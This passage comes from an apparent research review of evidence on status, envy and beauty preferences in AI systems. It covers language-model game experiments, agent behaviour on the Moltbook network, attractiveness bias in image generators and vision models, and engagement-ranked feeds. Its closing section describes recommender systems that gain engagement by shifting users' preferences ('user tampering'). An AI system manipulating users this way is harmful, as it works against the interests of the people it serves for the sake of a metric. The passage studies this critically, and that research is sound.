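
*U* = *x* − α max(*m* − *x*, 0) − β max(*x* − *m*, 0)

where α (envy) is the cost of each point by which one is behind, and β (guilt) is the cost of each point by which one is ahead. Someone with a positive *b* has α = *b* and β = −*b*: they dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead. An inequality-averse person dislikes both.

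*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated these weights for Google's Gemma with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Gemma accepted almost any positive offer. Its estimated weights were 0.454 for envy and 0.542 for guilt, whereas people usually have more envy than guilt. The envy estimate may still be too high, since under the formula anyone who accepts 1 unit out of 10 has an envy weight (α) of at most 1/8.

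With these weights, a model would value A in the table above at 5 − 0.454 × 2 = 4.09 and B at 4 − 0.542 × 3 = 2.37, so it would choose A, unlike Claude, DeepSeek or Llama. Either the models differ greatly, or they behave differently in a game about sharing money than in one about evaluation scores.

*Outraged AI* (2025) found that GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models punished unfair splits more often than people did, and that the cost of punishing deterred them less. People punished more as the split became more unequal, while the models' punishment jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed about the same up to 20–10. Envy, as the formula defines it, grows with the gap, so the models' behaviour looks more like enforcing a rule against unequal splits than envy.

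*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) comes closer to finding competitive preferences. It studied agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, each with a persona, and estimated how much weight they gave to a partner's outcome. On average, they gave it less weight than people did. About 22% of people had a weight of zero or less, and roughly twice that share of the agents did. A negative weight, like a positive *b*, means the agent gains when the partner loses, but a weight of zero means only that the agent is indifferent.

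These results are hard to combine into one picture, and *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* suggests why. It gave three recent open models fifteen choice tests, most of them standard, and three games in which private and shared interests conflict. For both, it estimated how much weight the models gave to their own payoff, the other player's payoff, the gap between the two and the environment. The estimates from the tests did not consistently predict play in the games. A statistical model fitted to one game did help predict play in the others, which suggests that the choices reflect something stable. But these priorities were also easy to steer. When the researchers assigned personas with various priorities, including a liking for unequal outcomes, the priorities they inferred from play broadly followed the instructions.

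### Rank between two copies of a model

Barkett's experiment measures how often models that rate film reviews defer to a partner model, meaning that they move their rating towards their partner's. It adapts a 1972 study in which Air Force personnel judged whether rectangles were mostly black or white. The theory behind that study predicts that people defer more to a partner they believe has a higher rank, even when rank is irrelevant to the task. Each row below covers about 500 trials and shows how often each model deferred.

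| Pair | Assigned ranks | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Senior and junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Senior and junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| | Junior and senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| | No information | 75.8% | 75.4% |

Assigned ranks created a clear hierarchy between identical copies, but only when the ranks were explicit. In a pilot, Barkett gave the models only descriptions of each other's credentials and expertise, and deference differed by 6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The difference was 35 points when the prompt named one model as team leader and stated whose judgement took precedence. Barkett concludes that the models were following an instruction about whom to believe, rather than picking up on prestige as people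 do.

Barkett also concludes that differences in capability outweigh status, but the table supports this less well. When ranks were equal, the stronger and the weaker model deferred almost equally often, so capability alone produced no hierarchy. GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred about three-quarters of the time whatever its rank. Compared with equal ranks, GPT-4.1 nano deferred much less when it was senior but no more when it was junior, perhaps because it already deferred so often.

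Even stranger, GPT-4.1 nano deferred to a weaker partner far more than to a copy of itself. Barkett suggests that models have an implicit sense of their relative ability, but in the last condition each model was given only one number about its partner. A simpler explanation is that two copies of one model probably agree more often than two different models do, and a model can't move towards a partner that gave the same rating.

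### AI agents on a social network

Barkett's models had no way to gain or lose rank, but agents can do both on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the site as similar to Reddit, with posts, votes, a reputation score called karma and a leaderboard. Many of the agents also work as personal assistants or coding tools, and some have links to human operators.

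*Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that upvotes on Moltbook were extremely unequal in the site's first twelve days, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992 (0 is an even spread and 1 means a single recipient gets everything). The paper offers three possible causes. Models may have learned from human writing to defer to popular accounts. Public vote counts and trending feeds may make popular accounts more popular still, and at machine speed. Or models may be too agreeable to challenge the top accounts. The second cause could produce such inequality even if no agent cared about status, because agents that read trending posts first will also vote on them first.

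The same problem affects a finding in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026). Agents with more karma tended to have more followers (a correlation of 0.43), which the paper interprets as a sign that agents trust those with a good record. But more visible agents would gain both karma and followers even if other agents didn't trust them.

Some agents talk about status. The best-connected accounts listed in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) include one described as "The King of Moltbook" and another as "speedrunning Moltbook karma". But a human operator may have written those descriptions or asked for them.

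The best evidence of status-seeking comes from *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and those posts drifted away from their stated personas. People who chase approval behave similarly. But *Form Without Function* (2026) found that votes carried little signal and that posting volume changed when the agents' instructions changed. It concluded that instructions drive most of the platform's dynamics. The extra posting could therefore come from an instruction to build on success, or from an operator who noticed the votes. To test this, researchers could add upvotes to randomly chosen posts and hide the vote counts from half of the agents. If the votes affected only the agents that could see them, the agents would be responding to esteem, or at least to vote counts.

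### Tying the behaviour to training data

Barkett points out that the models were almost certainly trained on the 1972 study and much else about status, and proposes testing models trained without social psychology. That would show whether the models are reproducing published experiments. But models trained this way could still learn people's concern with rank from novels, forum posts and advertisements.

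A broader experiment would train the same model on four versions of its data. The first would be unchanged, the second would leave out passages in which people judge their lives against other people's, and the third would include extra passages of that kind. The fourth would leave out as much text as the second, but other text from the same sources, to show the effect of removing data by itself. Researchers would test all the models before and after giving them the same further training.

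Two simple choices would measure *b* better than the four-option tables. In the first, a model chooses between (5, 5 + *g*) and (4, 4), again with its own points first. It prefers the second option if *b* is greater than 1/*g*, so a model that switches when *g* reaches 5 has a *b* of 0.2. In the second, it chooses between (5, 5) and (4, 4 − *g*). The threshold is the same, but the model gives up a point to get ahead rather than to avoid falling behind. An inequality-averse model would switch only in the first choice. The prompt should not mention evaluation or rivals.

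The researchers would also have to check that each model still understands envy, for instance by asking it to predict what an envious person would choose. Otherwise a lower *b* might only mean that the model misunderstood the task. They would need several training runs for each version of the data, because even a thousand answers from one model are weak evidence about the effect of its data. This is expensive, so fine-tuning on stories about pay, as suggested earlier, is a more realistic first step.

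To test for status-seeking, researchers could offer the same models a higher title in exchange for points. The peer would see the title in half of the trials, and nobody would see it in the other half. A model that gave up points only when the peer could see the title would be seeking esteem.

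## How do AI models treat physical appearance, and how does that affect people?

When someone asks an image generator for a picture of a nurse, it has to invent the nurse's face. If it consistently invents attractive faces, it has a preference about appearance, at least in the sense of a stable pattern in its choices. Models that read images can show a similar pattern when they judge people in photographs. Researchers have measured both patterns, and a few experiments have tested how generated pictures affect the people who see them.

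### How a filter chooses the training pictures

Many developers start with billions of captioned images from the web and use software to pick out the ones that look best. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits a widely used program of this kind, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores images from 1 to 10. First, a network called CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, turns the picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. A much smaller network then uses those numbers to predict how much people would like the picture.

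The smaller network learned from 428,632 images that people had scored. About 60% came from an English-language photography contest site, where each picture had received around 200 votes between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were early AI-generated images scored by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active enthusiasts supplied 87.4% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers scored the remaining 6%. Outside the contest site, the typical image had only one rating. Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of the non-profit LAION, built the predictor alone and made several design choices by his own taste.

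Unlike the other raters, the contest voters judged pictures as entries on a theme, and entries on unhappy themes such as fear tended to score lower. The predictor may therefore have learned to give low scores to gloomy pictures as well as ugly ones.

LAION ran the predictor on web images with English captions. About 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 of those, or one in 1,900, scored at least 6.5. Stability AI used images selected in this way to pretrain the earliest versions of its generator, Stable Diffusion. To find out what the predictor favours, Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of the top-scoring images with those of the whole set. Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for a word *w* is

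PMI(*w*) = log(share of top-scoring captions containing *w* / share of all captions containing *w*)

Suppose "garden" appears in 2% of all captions and in 4% of the captions of top-scoring images. Its PMI is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A word equally common in both sets has a PMI of zero, and a word that is rarer in the top-scoring set has a negative PMI.

Among the terms for groups of people, "woman" and "women" had the highest PMI. Captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common in the top set than expected by chance. The filter also favoured captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians over those mentioning Jews or Muslims. "White" and "Latino" (with its variants) both had a PMI of −0.95, so they were about 40% to 50% as common as expected, depending on the base of the logarithm. "White" appeared in 9,617 top-scoring captions and "Latino" in only 26.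 A search for "white" also finds white dresses and white walls, so the word's PMI is a poor measure of how the filter treats captions about white people.

The audit compared captions, not faces, so these results don't show that the filter selects for beautiful people. The predictor does seem to give realistic images much higher scores. When Taylor and colleagues ran it on paintings, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic city scenes, scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. Favouring pictures of women could still make generated faces more attractive if the women in the top-scoring photographs are unusually good-looking, but this is conjecture.

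### Are generated faces more attractive than real ones?

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) examined 51,300 faces from 27 AI generators released between 2022 and 2026, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and xAI. The prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels with two sexes and eight occupations, and never mentioned beauty. A typical prompt asked for a Korean female lawyer facing the camera. The researchers compared these faces with 89,435 photographs of real people from six research collections.

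Three programs scored every face for attractiveness. The two main ones, SCUT and MEBeauty, were trained on people's ratings of faces, and the third, SwinFace, on labels attached to celebrity photographs. On average, generated faces scored 1.23 standard deviations above photographed faces under SCUT, 0.94 under MEBeauty and 0.43 under SwinFace. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 1.23 means a random generated face would score higher than a random photographed face about 80% of the time.

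The size of the gap depends heavily on which photographs are used for comparison. FairFace supplied more than three-quarters of them. The gap was close to zero under both main programs with the photographs used to train MEBeauty, which were collected for research on beauty. With the standardised portraits of the Chicago Face Database, it was 1.98 under SCUT and 1.08 under MEBeauty. Because the gap remains with standardised portraits, poor lighting and odd angles are unlikely to explain all of it, though generated people may also smile more than people in research portraits.

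Human raters also found the generated faces more attractive. In a separate study, 550 adults in the United States rated 1,374 of the images from 1 to 7, seeing only the face, without hair, clothes or background. The photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with at least ten rated images scored between 0.34 and 2.06 points higher. The difference appeared for both male and female faces and within each of six broad racial and ethnic groups. Women attracted to men rated generated women 1.37 points above photographed ones, so sexual attraction doesn't fully explain the difference.

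Alvero and colleagues also compared the generated faces with a much harder benchmark, 14,917 profile photographs of professional fashion models. The fashion models scored higher on average under both main programs, but 23% of all generated faces, and 37% of the female ones, scored above the median fashion model.

The programs' scores and the human ratings lead to different conclusions about whether newer generators have moved closer to real faces. The table shows how far each generator's faces scored above photographs. The middle column gives the average across the three programs in standard deviations, and the last column gives the human ratings in points on the seven-point scale.

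| Generator | Gap according to the programs | Gap according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |

Midjourney and OpenAI have both reduced the gap according to the programs' scores, but people's attractiveness ratings have risen for Midjourney's faces and changed little for OpenAI's. The programs scored faces from Google's Nano Banana Pro below photographs on average, while people rated them 0.37 points above photographs.

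The human ratings deserve more trust than the programs' scores, which correlate only moderately with them (0.48 to 0.61). SCUT also narrowly missed the standard the researchers had set for it in advance. Alvero and colleagues suggest that programs trained on real photographs may be less sensitive to whatever makes the newest synthetic faces appealing, but did not test this. A developer who relied on such a program to check for beauty bias could conclude that the problem was nearly solved even though human viewers saw no improvement.

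### Whose faces come out as attractive

Averaged over all generators and programs, faces from prompts with the label "White" scored highest for attractiveness. The top-scoring group varied by program, with Korean faces first under MEBeauty, but Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces took the bottom three places under all three programs, and Nigerian faces were always last. Under both main programs, each of the 27 generators produced White faces that scored higher than its Black and Nigerian faces.

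To check whether the White–Black difference came from the programs being biased towards white faces, Alvero and colleagues also ran them on photographs of real people. The difference was much smaller in the photographs than in the generated faces: 0.23 versus 0.61 under SCUT, 0.38 versus 0.74 under MEBeauty, and 0.03 versus 0.17 under SwinFace.

They also measured how much higher generated faces of each group scored than photographs of the same group, which cancels out any fixed bonus that a program gives to White faces. The gain was 0.73 standardised units larger for White faces than for Black ones under SCUT, and 0.69 larger under MEBeauty. This comparison can't rule out that a program adds more to its score for the same smooth skin or flattering light on a White face than on a Black one.

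Skin tone alone doesn't seem to explain the ordering. After adjusting for skin lightness, apparent age, facial fat, image blur and 38 other features such as hair and make-up, 77% of the White–Black gap remained under SCUT and 99% under MEBeauty. The gap vanished under SwinFace, but the same network produced both the attractiveness score and most of the features adjusted for, so the adjustments may have removed the difference the researchers wanted to measure.

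Scores also varied with the label in the prompt, even within broad groups. Faces generated from the label "Nigerian" scored below those from "Black", "Mexican" below "Hispanic or Latino", and "Indian" below "South Asian", while "Korean" scored above "East Asian". The generators may have learned how much esteem people attach to each label, as well as what people from each group look like. That would be close to a preference about status, though nobody has tested the generators for one.

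### Good looks as a sign of good character

People often assume that attractive people are also cleverer and kinder, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, looked for it in 26,400 faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the newer 3.5 Medium. They asked for people who were attractive, intelligent, trustworthy, sociable or happy, for people with the opposite traits, and for people with no stated trait. Two other networks then converted each face into numbers, so that the researchers could measure the distance between any two faces. For each trait, they calculated

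*L* = average distance to "unattractive" faces − average distance to "attractive" faces

A positive *L* means faces with the trait look more like the generator's attractive faces. In both generators, *L* was generally positive for good traits and negative for bad ones. Smiling could explain part of this, since happy and sociable people smile, and "attractive" people may smile in generated pictures too. It is a less obvious explanation for the result for intelligence.

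When no trait was stated, Stable Diffusion 2.1 mostly generated faces that were closer to the unattractive ones. In version 3.5, women's faces were closer to the attractive ones as measured by both networks, while men's were closer by only one network's measure, and less strongly. The newer model also generated younger people. Doh and colleagues did not ask human raters whether the "attractive" faces were attractive, but Alvero and colleagues ran their three programs on the same images, and all three clearly separated the "attractive" faces from the "unattractive" ones.

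Doh and colleagues then ran the faces through three gender classifiers. One of them, InsightFace, recognised 84.8% of the "happy" women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as women, but only 28.5% of the "unhappy" ones. The researchers attribute this to classifier bias against women who don't fit a beauty standard. The image generator might also have contributed, because each face was labelled with the sex named in its prompt. If Stable Diffusion drew unhappy women with more masculine faces, even an unbiased classifier could misclassify them.

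In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked two open image generators for people with particular features, such as frizzy hair or a hooked nose. They made 5,984 images, and 60 social media users in the UK rated 1,200 of them. Raters placed 86.5% of the images in the three lightest of six skin types and judged 74% of the people to be between 18 and 34. The study had no matching set of photographs, so we can't tell from these figures how much the generators exaggerate what is already on the web.

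The researchers expected the generators to often fail to draw unflattering features, but the evidence was mixed. Some examples fit that expectation, such as a prompt for a "woman with narrow lips" that produced a woman with full ones. Across the ratings, however, images of women with unflattering features matched their prompts best. Prompts with unflattering features also tended to produce more sexualised images, even though the developers of one generator, F-Lite, say they trained it only on "safe for work" images. Flattering descriptions of men had a similar effect, so the sexualisation isn't limited to unflattering features.

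### Web data, filter or tuning?

An image generator's tendency to produce attractive faces could come from any stage of its development. People may post only their best photographs, data filters may favour flattering pictures, and preference tuning may reward attractive faces. The evidence for a possible effect is strongest for tuning, because raters are known to favour attractive faces, but nobody has measured how much tuning contributes to the difference in attractiveness between generated faces and photographs.

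StyleGAN2, an older generator, provides a rough comparison because it was trained before developers began tuning image generators on people's preferences. It learned from a curated set of face photographs called FFHQ. In Alvero and colleagues' tests, its faces scored 0.45 standard deviations above those photographs under SCUT and 0.39 under MEBeauty, while faces from the 27 newer generators scored 1.25 and 0.87 above them. So a generator can produce faces somewhat more attractive than its training data without preference tuning. The newer generators' higher scores could come from tuning, or from different data and filters. The comparison used only 211 StyleGAN2 faces, and under SwinFace they scored higher than the newer generators' faces.

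The filter is a poor explanation for the racial ordering. Taylor and colleagues found that captions mentioning Asian or African people were more likely to reach the top set than captions mentioning Europeans, the reverse of what we would expect if the filter removed Black faces. This isn't decisive, because captions rarely mention that someone is white, and the filter could keep many pictures of a group but choose unflattering ones. Heavy filtering also doesn't guarantee a large beauty gap. According to Taylor and colleagues, PixArt-Sigma's developers used the LAION predictor to select data, yet human raters scored the generator's faces only 0.50 points above photographs, one of the smallest gaps in the audit.

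Comparing successive versions of a commercial generator doesn't show which stage of development shapes the faces it produces, because companies change the data, filters, tuning and architecture together and disclose little about any of them. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the same generator with one stage removed and ask people to rate the faces.

Users can add their own bias through "negative prompts", which list what a picture should not contain. Dinkar and colleagues found the word "ugly" in the recommended negative prompt for one photorealistic model. People who copy such a prompt are asking for better-looking faces, perhaps without noticing. Neither Dinkar and colleagues nor Alvero and colleagues used negative prompts, so the prompts can't explain their results. But negative prompts might make everyday images even more flattering.

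### Models that judge photographs

An AI system may also favour attractive people when it analyses images rather than generates them. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models that take both images and text, using photographs of 462 people, each in an original version and one altered by a beauty filter. Human raters had found 96.1% of the people more attractive after filtering and none less attractive. Because the same person appears in both versions, differences between people can't explain a change in a model's answers.

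For each face, the model had to choose between two answers, such as "confident" and "insecure". The 91 pairs of answers covered jobs, traits and social conditions such as wealth. The researchers repeated each question with the options in different orders, for a total of more than seven million prompts.

The filter significantly changed the models' answers in 83.8% of the scenarios on average (the paper's abstract gives 86.2%). In the 33 scenarios that set a good trait against a bad one, it did so in 92.6%, and the filtered face nearly always got the good trait. The effect was stronger for women's faces than for men's in all seven models. In five of them, filtering also widened the gap between the model's judgements of men and women.

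These percentages show how often a difference was detectable, not how large it was. With hundreds of faces and repeated questions, even a slight shift can be statistically significant. The filter may also make people look younger, so some of the effect could be a preference for youth. The models couldn't answer that a face reveals nothing about confidence, so forcing them to choose may have exaggerated their preferences. Khan and colleagues suspected this had happened with GPT-4o.

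The models were small, with 4 to 13 billion parameters. Gulati and colleagues had to leave out commercial models because the photographs' licences forbade sending the images to outside companies. Alvero and colleagues considered using more advanced models for their hiring task, but dropped the idea after a small pilot with deliberately irrelevant images. The models could describe the images but did not consistently take them into account when judging candidates. A model that links beauty with confidence when forced to choose might ignore a photograph when it has a CV to read.

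### Judging real people after seeing generated ones

Seeing very attractive people can make others look worse by comparison, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Experiments in the 1980s found this effect with real people. Alvero and colleagues tested whether seeing AI-generated faces could also make job applicants look worse.

In the study, 570 adults in the United States assessed applicants for a customer service job. Everyone first rated the same four candidates, which showed how strict each participant was. Participants then saw 20 more profiles. Twelve were identical for everyone and had photographs of real people. The other eight, mixed in among them, had unmodified photographs for one group, retouched versions of them for the second, and AI-generated faces for the third. The written qualifications were the same in every group.

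The table shows how participants rated the twelve real candidates that everyone saw. Hireability and trustworthiness are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Other faces the group saw | Advanced to interview | Hireability | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified photographs | 77.4% | 5.26 | 5.22 |
| Retouched photographs | 78.2% | 5.26 | 5.23 |
| AI-generated faces | 72.5% | 5.07 | 5.00 |

Participants who had seen the AI-generated faces rejected about one more in every twenty real candidates. They also rated the candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness, after adjustment for strictness. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

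However, the AI-generated faces were unusually attractive. The researchers had chosen eight with an average rating of 5.75, while the unmodified photographs averaged 2.99. Even GPT Image 1.5, whose faces people liked best in the audit, averaged only 5.16. Ordinary generated faces might therefore have a smaller effect or none. The retouching, by contrast, was mild. It smoothed and brightened the skin, and nobody measured whether people found the results more attractive. The experiment also doesn't show that AI-generated faces do more harm than equally attractive real ones, because no group saw photographs of very attractive real people.

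The two sets of faces also differed in their racial mix. In an earlier task, people had recognised these AI-generated faces as artificial 79% of the time, so participants might have grown suspicious of all the photographs. A general dislike of fake pictures is an unlikely explanation, though, because participants rated the candidates with AI-generated faces as slightly more trustworthy than those with real ones.

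If contrast caused the effect, one might expect it to grow with each AI-generated face, or to be strongest right after one. Alvero and colleagues found neither pattern, though a study of this size could miss them. The results for hireability and interviews were only just statistically significant, and all of them come from one session about one job. They are a better reason to run a larger experiment than to warn employers.

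The generated faces may have raised the standard against which participants judged the candidates, which is *m* in the formula for comparison-based preferences. The experiment did not test whether participants also came to care more about looks.

### How viewers see their own bodies

Generated bodies seem to follow the same ideals as generated faces. The University of Toronto's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* (2025) describes how researchers there coded 300 images from Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. Images of athletes were far more likely than other images to show very low body fat and highly defined muscles. Real athletes are also leaner than most people, so this alone doesn't prove exaggeration. Stronger evidence comes from a Czech study, *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women*, in which people attracted to women rated AI-generated nudes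 as more sexually attractive than real photographs. Many participants came from a sexuality research panel, so they may not be typical.

Celebrities' status could help explain which body types AI-generated influencers have. Katy Bruchmann, who runs a social comparison lab at Santa Clara University, argues in Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026) that very thin celebrities become the ideal because of their status and that virtual influencers then copy them. This is an expert's opinion rather than a measured effect.

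Few experiments have tested how such images affect viewers' feelings about their own bodies. The Saudi newspaper Okaz describes one with women aged 18 to 31. Those who saw AI-generated "ideal" bodies became less satisfied with their own almost immediately, unlike those who saw AI-generated women of varied sizes cooking or painting. This result deserves little weight because it comes from a newspaper's account. The activities could also explain some of the difference, since a picture of someone painting draws attention away from her figure.

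Labelling images as AI-generated may not protect viewers' body image. *Filtering Trust* reports an experiment in which 296 women who regularly used social media viewed AI-generated images of people. Researchers told a randomly chosen group, but not the rest, about AI's role. This information lowered trust in the technology but did not prevent harm to body image. It seems people can compare themselves with someone they know doesn't exist. Because both groups saw AI-generated images, the experiment can't show whether these are worse for viewers than ordinary photographs.

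AI-generated pictures of oneself invite another kind of upward comparison, in which people compare themselves with a better-looking version of themselves. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* studied 302 children in Mexico and found that average body satisfaction was 3.0 among those with little exposure to generative AI, 2.7 among those with moderate exposure and 2.1 among those with a lot. The exposure may have lowered their satisfaction, but children who already disliked their looks may also have been keener to see improved versions of themselves. The second explanation fits surveys of 780 people in India by Garg and colleagues (2026), summarised in the review *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, in which people's ideals about their own appearance predicted how much they used AI beauty filters.

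## What does ranking for engagement favour, and can it change what users want?

A social media user sees a tiny fraction of the posts available, and those posts affect whom she compares herself with. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms selects videos. Software first narrows billions of videos to several million candidates and scores them by predicted engagement. It then sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone and repeats the process when she needs more. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds.

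### How the score works

In its simplest form, the score is a weighted sum:

score = Σₖ *w*ₖ × *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the predicted probability or amount of an action *k*, such as a like or a second of viewing, and *w*ₖ is its weight. The company chooses the weights to suit its business goals. Twitter's algorithm used ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

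Here is an invented example with a weight of 1 per like, 5 per comment and 0.02 per second of viewing.

| Post | Predicted likes | Predicted comments | Predicted seconds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's news | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
| A clip of an ideal physique | 0.06 | 0.03 | 14 | 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.28 = 0.49 |

The clip scores much higher than the friend's news, although a user is 40% less likely to like it. More than half of its score comes from viewing time, which counts the same whether the user feels envy or delight. The result also depends on the weights. If a comment counted no more than a like and viewing time didn't count, the friend's news would score 0.12 and the clip 0.09.

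Luo and colleagues' figures suggest that many videos about looks don't hold users' attention well. Users in their control group got about 12 videos a day in the category "Appearance / Looks" and played 1.7 of them, or 14%. They played 15% of the selfie videos, compared with 46% of the comedy videos. The platform may keep recommending appearance videos because the few people who play them respond strongly, or because creators post so many, but the figures don't show why. Users who skip a video can still compare themselves with the person in it. Each video on this platform fills the screen and starts automatically, so they get at least a glimpse of someone better-looking before they swipe.

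### Why clicks can diverge from what people want

Ranking by engagement assumes that people's behaviour shows what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) questions this with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

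Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a deliberate self. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a probability *q* that she still has something to gain from continuing. Until that runs out, an item is worth *v* to her on average, and each item costs her *W*, the value of what she could be doing instead. If she uses the platform at all, then on average

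items watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session she wants, and the second covers the part after she would rather have stopped. Suppose *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, and the platform gradually makes its content harder to put down.

| *p* | Items watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
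| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The company sees only the middle column. Engagement rises steadily while the user gets less and less out of it, until she suddenly quits. Just before that point, engagement peaks at 20 items and the platform is worth nothing to her. But better content can also lengthen sessions. If it raised *q* to 0.95 while *p* stayed at zero, she would also watch 20 items, and they would be worth 20 to her. Session length alone can't distinguish these cases, so a company that relied on it could make its users worse off even if it cared only about their happiness.

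In the model, users correctly foresee how long they will overrun. People who underestimate this could keep coming back to a platform that makes them worse off. The model also treats the deliberate self's preferences as the real ones. That is reasonable for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but what people say they want can also be misleading. If there is a taboo on vanity, as Bottan and colleagues suggest, some people who enjoy looking at perfect bodies will deny it in a survey.

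Users can try to train the feed by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what this takes. Suppose a user always watches her friends' news when it appears, for 5 seconds on average, and a physique clip holds her for 14 seconds once she starts it. For the clip to average less viewing time than the news, she must start it less than 5/14 of the time, which means skipping it more than about 64% of the time. Each time she skips it, she gives up whatever she would have enjoyed in the clip, and the benefit comes later. Shirali finds that only users who look far enough ahead will think this worthwhile, and that for everyone else the algorithm's goal prevails. A small, deliberate signal of disinterest, such as an extra click, makes the feed much easier to steer.

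### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 to see how far a real feed departs from what users say they want. For each of 806 recruited users in the United States, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed they came from. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations.

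| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24 each), and they left readers with a lower opinion of those opponents (−0.17). Readers felt slightly happier as well as angrier. Milli and colleagues got similar results when they had GPT-4, rather than the readers, judge the tweets' content.

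The last row of the table is the most relevant to stated preferences. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but clearly preferred the recent tweets when the subject was politics. So the audit shows a conflict between engagement and stated preference for political tweets, but doesn't show that people dislike engagement ranking in general. The findings may not generalise, because the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and judging about twenty tweets in a row is unlike ordinary scrolling.

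Milli and colleagues set out partly to test a theory by William Brady and others that people have a learned or evolved bias towards "PRIME" information (prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional) and that ranking algorithms exploit it. The results support the emotional part. The audit didn't measure prestige, the part closest to status. Ranking may favour posts about wealth and success as it favours angry ones, but this is an extrapolation.

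### How creators adapt

Ranking also affects what people post. Suppose a fitness enthusiast shares both family news and physique clips, and the posts score as in the invented example. The clips reach more people and bring in more followers, so she makes more of them, and other creators copy her. If the share of such clips among new posts doubles from 10% to 20%, a user who has switched to a chronological feed may also see about twice as many. The people this user compares herself with now look better on average, which raises *m*, even though no algorithm ranks her feed.

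Milli and colleagues point out that their audit could understate the long-term effects of ranking for engagement. If Twitter's users had already learned to write angrier tweets because these spread further, the chronological feed would be angrier too, and the gap between the feeds would shrink. The same problem affects any experiment that changes the ranking for a few users while creators go on posting for everyone else. The ranking algorithm also influences whom people follow, and so what appears in the chronological feed. The audit compared the feeds at a single point in time and did not measure the size of either effect.

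### When changing the user pays

So far, the user's tastes have stayed the same, but a system could also gain engagement by changing them. In another invented example, ordinary posts earn 6 units of engagement today and 6 tomorrow. Posts that invite comparison earn only 5 today, but they make the user more concerned with how she compares with others, so similar posts earn 9 tomorrow. A system that maximises today's engagement shows the ordinary posts, but one that maximises the two-day total shows the comparison posts, which earn 14 units rather than 12. It would still do so if it discounted tomorrow's engagement, provided that a unit tomorrow counted for more than a third of a unit today.

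The system can do this without a concept of envy, because it only has to learn from past data that one sequence of posts leads to more engagement than another. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe the mechanism with a causal diagram. Each recommendation affects the user's opinions, which the system can't observe, and those opinions affect her later clicks. A system trained to maximise long-run clicks can therefore gain by changing her opinions in ways that make her click more. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering".

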